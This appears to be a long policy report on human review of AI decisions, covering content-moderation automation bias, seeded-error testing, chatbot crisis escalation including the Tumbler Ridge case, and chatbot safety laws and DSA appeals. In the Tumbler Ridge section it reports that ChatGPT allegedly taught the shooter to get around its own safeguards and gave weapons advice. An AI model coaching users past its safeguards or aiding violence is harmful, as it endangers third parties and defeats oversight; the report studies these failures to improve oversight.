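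Competent reviewers know the language, the slang and the rule, as well as where the classifier tends to fail. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's mistakes during training, since research has found that this can reduce automation bias. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. On a platform where AI handles all the easy cases, new moderators would have to start with the hard ones.

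Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories of support. According to the EDPS, advisers could override the software, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A moderator is in a similar position if confirming a removal takes one click but restoring a post requires a written explanation to a team leader.

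That arrangement also weakens reviewers' motivation to look for errors, as do targets for the number of cases per hour. A contractor who opens the conversation and finds the chess match has helped a stranger but fallen behind colleagues who clicked "confirm" without checking.

A reviewer needs all five conditions at once. If each is independently present in 90% of cases, all five are present in only 59%. A platform that improves its training but keeps the same hourly targets may therefore see little benefit.

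### Automation bias and the loss of vigilance

Even a reviewer with enough time can be misled by the AI's verdict. Someone who reads "threat, 93%" before the comment itself may find the word "dead" and stop looking for evidence against the verdict. This is automation bias. Time pressure can make it worse, according to a 2017 study that the EDPS cites.

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch the AI's errors. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. A moderation tool that highlights the word "dead" to explain a mistaken removal could similarly make the mistake more convincing.

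Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. If a spam filter makes one mistake in 10,000 removals, a reviewer who checks 240 removals a day will see a mistake about once every 42 working days. After weeks of confirming correct decisions, the reviewer may no longer be reading closely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, noting that a company automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it well.

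A reviewer who misses the AI's error may still be blamed for it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for responsibility without control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

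The EDPS discusses a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber's design had not done enough to guard against it. After a wrongful ban, a platform's log may record which moderator approved it, but probably not that the moderator had ten seconds and could see only the risk score. An investigation should therefore begin with what the reviewer could see and do.

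### Experiments on people who check AI

#### Medicine and hiring

The effect of a wrong suggestion can be very large. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

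| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The comparison does not show how they would have done without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Automation bias could well carry over to platforms, but the effect may not be the same size. Moderators handle far more cases than radiologists, have much less training and usually choose between leaving a post up and taking it down, not between several categories.

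People don't always follow the AI, though. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

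One group of 460 decided without AI. Another 474 received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of AI they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They often followed neither, and chose an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

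The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that these participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. These findings probably apply to moderators too, who work under their employer's targets and rarely learn what happened after a decision. The 55% figure is less useful for a platform, because choosing between two applicants is a different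 task from checking whether a post breaks a written rule.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content creation tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to do better when people working alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

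If Meta's new models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, as the company claims, letting those reviewers overrule the models on ordinary cases could lead to more mistakes. But the averages cover many tasks and interfaces, so they can't predict the result for a particular queue. Reviewers may still be better than the AI at one type of case, such as threats in a regional dialect.

#### Moderation

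Two recent experiments are closer to the work platforms do. *Power Echoes (2026)* studied how people moderate online conflicts in which one party has more power than the other. Fifty participants worked either alone or with suggestions labelled as AI-generated, which the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgments. Participants working alone showed five kinds of bias towards the more powerful party, and these biases persisted with the suggestions. However, suggestions that gave reasons against the more powerful party could encourage participants to support the weaker one. The sample was small, but the result suggests that even good advice may not correct a reviewer's own bias.

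In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two that were illegal under German criminal law, and had to choose the legal provision that applied. Some had no AI help, some saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and others saw arguments for and against several provisions.

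In both groups with AI, the help was correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other, where it pointed to a provision that was similar to the right one, too broad, or irrelevant. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. When they chose wrongly, their answer tended to be legally closer to the right one. The single suggestion made decisions faster when it was correct, but it didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports and sometimes made those reasons worse.

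The participants were ordinary users who each judged only two illegal posts, so the experiment can't show whether moderators would still read both sides of the argument on their two-hundredth case of the day. But it suggests that how a tool presents its advice affects how many errors people catch.

#### Moderators compared with experts

Professional expertise may protect people from automation bias more than the mammography study suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found automation bias in nine of the experiments it collected and none in four others. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by working quickly.

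Moderators fall between the two groups. They know the rules and do the task every day, but hourly targets can give them the same reason to hurry that crowd workers have. A platform may therefore be able to reduce automation bias by changing how it rewards the work, even if it can't recruit people with years of professional training.

### When review does more good than harm

A platform can calculate whether review reduces the total number of mistakes. Let *p* be the share of reviewed cases in which the AI was wrong, *s* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of the AI's correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the total only if

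*p* · *s* > (1 − *p*) · *f*, which is the same as *p* > *f* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly reverse 5% of its correct decisions. The break-even point is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7%. The table gives the results for 100,000 reviewed cases:

| AI decisions that are wrong | Errors corrected | New errors | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 4,900 | −3,700 |
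| 8% | 4,800 | 4,600 | +200 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 4,500 | +1,500 |
| 30% | 18,000 | 3,500 | +14,500 |

When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, these reviewers make about four new errors for each one they correct. They wrongly reverse only 5% of the AI's correct decisions, but there are far more correct decisions than incorrect ones. When the AI is wrong in 8% of cases, review barely helps, and the 417 reviewers in the earlier staffing example would together gain a net of only 200 correct decisions a day.

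The calculation counts every mistake as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Failing to restore a post about a missing child could be much worse than restoring an advertisement by mistake. At an error share of 2%, review is still worthwhile if each error the reviewers correct would have done more than about four times the harm of each error they add. If the AI removes suspected death threats, the errors reviewers add can be the more harmful ones, because each wrongful reversal could put a real threat back online.

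The detection rate and the wrongful reversal rate also affect each other. Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to signal detection: the overseer collects evidence that something is wrong and intervenes once there is enough. A reviewer who requires less evidence will catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions. Under the standard model of signal detection, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct decisions could, with the same skill, intervene more cautiously and catch 30% of errors while wrongly reversing about 0.8% of correct decisions. The break-even point would fall to about 2.6%. If the same reviewer intervened more readily, they might catch 80% of errors but wrongly reverse about 14.5% of correct decisions, and the break-even point would rise to about 15%.

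Attitudes to AI can have a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop (2025)*, an experiment on people who corrected AI-generated data, those with a more negative view of AI made more corrections, including unnecessary ones, while those with a more favourable view missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but the formula shows why they might not be on a platform where the AI is rarely wrong. It is therefore poor guidance to tell reviewers to be sceptical of the AI without also telling them how often it makes mistakes in their queue.

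### Designing the queue

#### Choosing the cases

The easiest way to make review more useful is to send reviewers the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of a million removals a day, one in ten was mistaken. Reviewing a random 100,000 of them would increase the number of correct decisions by 1,500. If the platform can select 100,000 cases of which 30% are errors, the same reviewers would increase it by 14,500.

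Selecting posts with low confidence scores misses the AI's confident mistakes, so the platform should also look for posts that two classifiers disagree on, that resemble posts reviewers restored last week, or that are in a language with a high measured error rate. Even the better queue would leave 70,000 mistaken removals unreviewed, so the platform would still need to improve the classifier.

#### Hiding the AI's verdict

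To reduce automation bias, a platform can ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's verdict. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage this with AI-assisted scans. When the two decisions differ, the reviewer can look again, and the AI's reason may help them notice something they overlooked.

If the queue contains only posts that the AI has removed, the reviewer can guess the AI's verdict even when its score is hidden. The platform should therefore mix in posts that the AI left up. Adding these posts and asking for an independent judgment both make the queue longer, so this approach suits bans and other serious decisions that can wait. For a livestream that may show an attack in progress, the reviewer needs to know at once what the AI has detected.

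Reasonable people can also disagree about how to apply some rules. For these rules, a tool could show arguments for and against finding a violation, as in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, without highlighting either conclusion.

#### Using a second reviewer

A second reviewer can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the two reviewers work together. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person check the first person's decision and having two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Reviewers who judge separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

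Doing this for every case would double the work, but a platform could send only proposed reversals to a second reviewer. If the AI gets 2% of decisions wrong, the reviewers in the example want to reverse 6,100 of 100,000 decisions. Requiring an equally skilled colleague to independently agree would correct 720 errors and add 245. Review would then gain 475 correct decisions instead of losing 3,700, for about 6% more work. The platform should mix these cases with others so that the colleague doesn't know someone has already proposed a reversal.

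This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. In practice, a comment that confuses one often confuses the other, so the gain would be smaller. Requiring agreement also leaves 1,280 of the AI's errors in place in this example, instead of 800. For a permanent ban, a platform might prefer to let either reviewer's objection stop the ban.

#### Testing with seeded errors

All of these calculations depend on the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch, which ordinary records don't show. When a reviewer confirms a wrong decision, the log records only that the reviewer agreed with the AI. A platform can measure this share with seeded errors, which are cases that it knows the AI decided wrongly and adds to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are.

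Airport security uses a similar method. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons or other threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. This measures their performance and also keeps them alert, because they see threats more often than they otherwise would.

Suppose a moderator reviews 4,800 cases in a month, and 50 are seeded errors. If the moderator catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank individual moderators. But for a team of 40 moderators, the 2,000 seeded errors give an estimate to within about two points and add only 1% to the work.

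The platform should also seed the queue with cases the AI got right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse it. If management counts only missed errors, reviewers can improve their scores by reversing more decisions, and the platform may not notice the damage. Experts should agree on the correct answer for each test case in advance. The cases should be as varied and difficult as real ones, since obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. The platform should use copies of old cases, so a wrong answer can't affect a real user.

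Seeded errors can test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake the test's designers thought of. Experts should therefore also re-examine a random sample of real decisions, including those that reviewers confirmed.

### Why the override rate proves so little

Platforms can easily count how often reviewers override the AI, and it is tempting to treat a high rate as a sign of independent judgment. But the override rate combines useful corrections and wrongful reversals: it equals *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*. Three very different teams can therefore have the same rate:

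| Team | AI decisions that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Reverses one case in 20 at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Misses three errors in four | 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% |

The Spanish police officers who followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases could have belonged to any of these teams. A high rate of rejecting the AI's advice is just as ambiguous. The hiring and banking professionals often rejected it, but the discriminatory system still changed whom they chose.

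A sudden change in the override rate can be a useful warning. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in the week after a platform raises its hourly targets, a manager should find out whether reviewers have stopped reading the cases. Developers might also have improved the classifier that week, and the team's results on seeded errors would help show which explanation is right.

Developers should check overrides before using them to retrain the AI. In the example with an error share of 2%, 4,900 of the 6,100 overrides (about 80%) are wrong, so retraining on all of them would teach the classifier the reviewers' mistakes.

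### Do oversight rules give false assurance?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, makes a more fundamental objection. He examined 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring it anyway can make matters worse, he argues, because the promise of human review makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use and shifts responsibility from the people who chose it to the employees who operate it.

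Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He would also let the public review this justification before the agency goes ahead.

His article concerns governments, but much of the argument applies to platforms. A company that promises human review of its bans may face less pressure to improve the software, even if its reviewers catch few mistakes. But a moderation error is often easier to reverse than a wrongful arrest. A platform can also measure how well its reviewers perform across thousands of similar cases, which gives it a better chance than many public agencies of finding out whether oversight works.

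Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be biased, mistaken or self-interested, and proposes institutional safeguards against this. As the EDPS summarises it, organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions and limit the powers of each oversight body. People affected by the system could challenge it in court. Laux also wants organisations to publish tests of how well their oversight works.

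This answers Green's objection that oversight depends too heavily on one fallible person. It deals less convincingly with incentives inside a company. Five employees who work to the same hourly target may approve the same careless decisions, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their employer's interests first. Rotation and group decisions will help only if some participants don't answer to the managers who set the targets.

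Gaube and colleagues respond by proposing layers of oversight. They accept that human oversight can create an illusion of control and that real-time oversight may be impossible for some systems, so they argue that developers and compliance staff should look for patterns that individual reviewers can't see. This works well for some of the failures above. For example, if the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases and review makes the results worse, a team overseeing the whole system can stop the routine review and have the developers correct the classifier.

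But the layers can fail together if each relies on unreliable information from the one below. If the compliance officer and the team that retrains the classifier receive only the override rate, they can't tell whether reviewers catch errors. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework, they didn't test whether the layers reduced harm.

Green is right to criticise rules that require a human reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer improves decisions. Both Laux and Gaube et al. offer sensible ways to organise oversight, but these still have to pass the test Green proposes. A platform should therefore measure the error share, the detection rate and the wrongful reversal rate in each queue before it describes human review as a safeguard. Without this evidence, it should treat the AI as if it were acting alone, as the EDPS recommends for cases in which people rely heavily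 on a system's advice.

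## Passing chatbot conversations to human staff

Other users can see and report the posts that moderators judge, but when someone tells a chatbot in private that they want to die or to attack a school, usually nobody else knows. The company that runs the chatbot may be the only one able to notice, and it has to decide when an automatic answer is enough and when an employee should read the conversation.

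When a classifier flags a conversation, the chatbot answers more carefully or gives a helpline number. In some cases, a trained employee then reads what the user wrote and may warn someone who can help, such as a relative or the police.

### What can go wrong at each step

The classifier can miss a conversation or flag a harmless one. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. Indirect signs are particularly easy to miss, as when someone who has written about despair for weeks mentions only that they have given away their dog. A novelist working on a suicide scene may be flagged by mistake because the scene contains the same words as a real crisis.

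At the second step, false alarms do little harm. The novelist sees a helpline number and carries on writing, so the company can set a low threshold for showing it. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that since September 2025 OpenAI has also sent some conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which OpenAI says apply safety guidelines more consistently.

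However, a user can ignore the helpline and keep talking, and the chatbot may become less safe as the conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might recommend a helpline at the first mention of suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In another test, with over 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% before. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower, but it also wrote the standards and built the automated test.

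The third step can come too late. Someone who writes at two in the morning may need help before the day shift arrives. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 5.6 employees if each spends 30 hours a week on cases, and that covers only the languages the person on duty speaks. Trained readers may also disagree. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed in only 71% to 77% of cases. Deciding whether a user is in danger is a different task but probably at least as hard.

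At the fourth step, an employee may recognise the danger but not act. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users planning to harm others. A small team read their conversations and could ban them, and if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI said it "may" tell the police. It did not report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Even a company that wants to help may not know the user's real name or location.

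### What reading them all would take

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million users. OpenAI says such conversations are hard to detect and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

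Suppose each of these people has one such conversation a week and an employee needs five minutes to read it. An employee who reads for 30 hours a week can handle 360 conversations, so OpenAI would need about 3,330 readers. That would be a large team but not an impossible one for a company of OpenAI's size.

The calculation assumes, however, that the classifier finds exactly the right people. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and about 8 million by mistake, and would still miss 120,000. The table shows the staff needed for this and three other approaches:

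| What employees do | Conversations a week | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the real cases, if software could find them perfectly | 1.2 million | 3,334 |
| Read everything the imperfect classifier flags | 9.07 million | 25,189 |
| Read the most urgent 1% of flagged conversations | 90,680 | 252 |
| Take over the real cases, for half an hour each | 1.2 million | 20,000 |

A company will therefore probably send only the most urgent flagged conversations to staff and leave the rest to the chatbot. The classifier's ranking then matters as much as the staff's skill, since they never see a conversation ranked just below the top 1%. As with removed posts, reviewing a random sample of the rest, with names hidden, would show what the ranking misses.

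### The Tumbler Ridge case

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed a teaching assistant and five children at a school before killing herself. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI had identified and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities".

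An automated system flagged ChatGPT conversations in which the Tumbler Ridge shooter described scenes of gun violence, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous Wall Street Journal sources cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* reports that some employees believed the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities. The leaders decided not to.

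OpenAI said that it tells the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not seen one in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's case. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company defends this high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and that reporting users raises privacy concerns.

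The classifier and the readers had both flagged this user seven months before the attack, but OpenAI made the wrong decision about what to do next. It banned her account, but she opened another. OpenAI found the second account only after the police had published her name, Castanet reports in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

The threshold also required OpenAI's staff to judge from the conversations alone how imminent the danger was. Police had visited the family's home several times because of mental health concerns, but they had not seen the conversations. A report from OpenAI would have let them consider the conversations alongside those visits. A liaison officer could first have checked whether the police already knew of the person, so a report need not have led to another visit.

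Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, and people can easily judge the reporting threshold too harshly in hindsight. Suppose OpenAI's staff debate 1,000 such accounts a year and one of the users later attacks someone. Reporting them all would give the police a chance to prevent that attack, but it would also draw police attention to 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. To choose a threshold sensibly, a company needs to know how many borderline cases it sees and what became of them.

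After the attack, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, listing immediate steps it would take. Castanet reports that the company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, prioritize the most dangerous offenders, and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police. It also promised stronger procedures for contacting the police when a conversation poses "an imminent and credible risk". This wording is nearly the same as that of the earlier threshold, so the effect depends on how staff interpret "imminent".

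In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The same month, an American journalist published some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. He found that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

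A media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had also given her advice about weapons and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). If the allegation is true and some of this happened after June, the classifier missed conversations at least as alarming as those that led to the ban.

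The public still cannot compare these claims with OpenAI's records. OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### What the law requires

New laws in California, New York and China require chatbot companies to respond when users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. None expressly requires an employee to read the conversation.

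California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a companion chatbot from talking with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of either. The definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on whether the system can meet someone's social needs, so it may cover some general assistants as well as apps sold as virtual friends. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

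From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. This number will be hard to interpret because it can fall when fewer users are in distress or when the classifier misses more of them. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular independent audits, but the final law requires neither.

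New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Under its section *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and must refer the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that the law does not define an "expression" of self-harm and hardly explains which efforts are reasonable. An operator whose classifier recognises only explicit statements could therefore argue that it complies.

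China came closest to requiring a human response. Its draft rules of December 2025 called for a "manual takeover of the conversation" when a user clearly raised self-harm, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described as striking and logistically complicated. The half-hour conversations in the table above suggest why it would be complicated. The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, dropped this requirement. Article 13, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, instead requires the provider to intervene with necessary measures, such as offering help, and to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, both of which software could do.

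The final rules do require providers to have content management staff suited to the size and type of the service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also notes that the safety assessments providers submit to the authorities must cover how they handle users in extreme situations. A regulator could use these assessments to ask whether anyone checks the software's decisions.

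| | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Companion chatbots | AI companions | Human-like services with ongoing emotional interaction |
| Required response | Refer the user to a crisis service | Detect the signs and refer the user to a crisis service | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Must a person take over? | No | No | No, although the draft required it |
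| Threats to other people | Not covered | Not covered | No express duty to warn the person threatened |
| Consequences | Users who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed |

Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes the New York penalties. China's maximum fine is small for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

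Neither American law would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because both concern people who may harm themselves. An earlier New York bill also covered possible physical harm to others, according to BillTrack50 (2025), but it did not pass. Companies therefore largely set their own policies on whether to warn anyone when a user threatens someone else.

California has since added further protections for children. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill. The law also requires independent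 child-safety audits, which the legislature had dropped from the 2025 law, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, often because no person is listening. If they learn that an employee may read their words, some will stop writing about suicide and so will not see the helpline number. False alarms strengthen this objection. In the example above, about 88% of the flagged conversations came from people who were not at risk, so reading every flagged conversation would expose about eight million people a week to a stranger for no benefit.

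One reply is to require stronger evidence for each more intrusive step. The chatbot might show a helpline number after a vague remark, but an employee would read the conversation only if the user had described a plan, and the company would contact the police only about serious danger. This protects most users, but Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of setting the last threshold too high. A company can reduce that risk by adding steps between a ban and a call to the police, such as getting a second opinion from a specialist in violent threats or checking for new accounts a week later.

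The company can also hide the user's name until an employee decides that someone needs help, record every time an employee opens a conversation, and prohibit any other use of the text. Employees still need context, as with the joke before the chess match, so showing them the whole flagged conversation without the name is usually better than showing a short extract with the name.

Alerting a trusted contact avoids some of the problems of involving the police. The user names a friend or relative in advance, and the company alerts that person in an emergency. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering letting users opt in to this for severe cases. China's rules require the providers they cover to ask for a guardian or emergency contact when users register. The rules also prohibit providers from giving conversation data to third parties without the user's consent or another legal basis. A provider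 can probably comply with both requirements by telling the contact that the user may need help, without sending the conversation.

Alerting a named contact works badly for people who have nobody to name, and it can be dangerous if the contact is the cause of the distress. A teenager whose father hits him may be less safe after the company alerts his father. Automatic notification is therefore risky even when the classifier correctly detects distress. Where time allows, a trained person should first read the conversation to see whom the user is afraid of.

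The privacy objection is strongest when only the user is in danger, since the user may reasonably prefer a helpline to a stranger's attention. It is weaker when the user threatens others, because the potential victims have no say in how private the conversation stays. OpenAI's policy of August 2025 made roughly this distinction. Having staff read conversations is easiest to justify for the small number that describe a plan to hurt someone else, provided that the staff have somewhere to report their concerns and the authority to do so.

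## Notices, labels and appeals for users

When an AI wrongly suspends an account, the owner is usually the first to notice. To get the account back, she has to learn what the platform did and why, and then reach someone who can reverse it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users in the EU rights to both, but a platform can formally comply and still send her an unhelpful notice and fail to have anyone read her complaint properly.

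### What the notice must contain

Suppose Ewa, a baker in Kraków, sells cakes through a social network. She posts a price list that includes "poppy, 500 g", meaning a poppy-seed cake. A classifier flags the post as an offer to sell drugs, and the platform suspends her account a second later.

Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, entitles Ewa to a "clear and specific" statement of reasons by the day the suspension starts. The same duty applies when a platform removes or demotes a post or stops someone's payments because of what they posted.

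| The notice must state | What Ewa's notice might say |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | We have suspended your account in all countries, with no end date |
| The facts behind it, including whether it followed a report | Your post of 4 May offered "poppy, 500 g". Nobody reported it |
| Any use of automated means | Software found the post and made the decision |
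| The law or rule, and why the content breaks it | Our terms prohibit selling drugs, and we took "poppy" to mean opium poppy |
| How to challenge the decision | You can complain to us, go to a certified dispute body or go to court |

The third row covers both finding the post and deciding what to do about it. A classifier might find a post that a moderator then judges, or software might do both. "We use a combination of technology and human review" describes the company's general practice, so Ewa can't tell from it which of these happened to her post. However, the law does not require the platform to reveal the classifier's score, its error rate or how long a moderator looked at the post.

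The notice must be specific enough for Ewa to use her right to complain. If it mentioned only "restricted goods", she might use her complaint to defend a photo of a rum cake when the platform had objected to something else. Meta started telling users which specific policy they had allegedly broken only in 2024, after repeated recommendations from the Oversight Board. It now also tells users when a government request led to a removal and, unless the law forbids it, which government body made the request.

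Most notices cite a company's own rules. Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports the Commission's finding that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their terms and conditions. The other 1% removed content that someone had reported as illegal.

A platform does not have to send a statement if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. The spam exception is sensible, since spammers would use the explanations to improve their next attempt. But if a classifier mistakes Ewa's daily cake advertisements for spam, she may hear nothing. Her advertisements are not deceptive, so she would still have a right to an explanation, but the platform would not know it had to send one.

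### How the complaint works

Article 20 of the DSA gives Ewa at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. People who reported a post can complain the same way if the platform leaves the post up. The platform must handle complaints in a timely and diligent way, though the law sets no deadline. If Ewa gives sufficient grounds, the platform must restore her account without undue delay. Either way, it must send her a reasoned decision and tell her where she can take the complaint next.

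The platform must take this decision under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The clearest way to comply is to have a Polish-speaking employee read Ewa's explanation and decide. If a language model decides and an employee approves its decisions a hundred at a time, the platform probably breaks the rule, because each decision still rests on the model alone even though there is a supervisor. If the model only drafts a decision and the employee reads the complaint before signing, the platform probably complies, although automation bias could make the employee too ready to sign.

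AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, recommends assessing a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. It concerns the GDPR, but the same criteria suit complaints under the DSA. Any reviewer needs the first four. Independence is an additional condition, which is hard to arrange if the reviewer reports to the manager who set the classifier's threshold.

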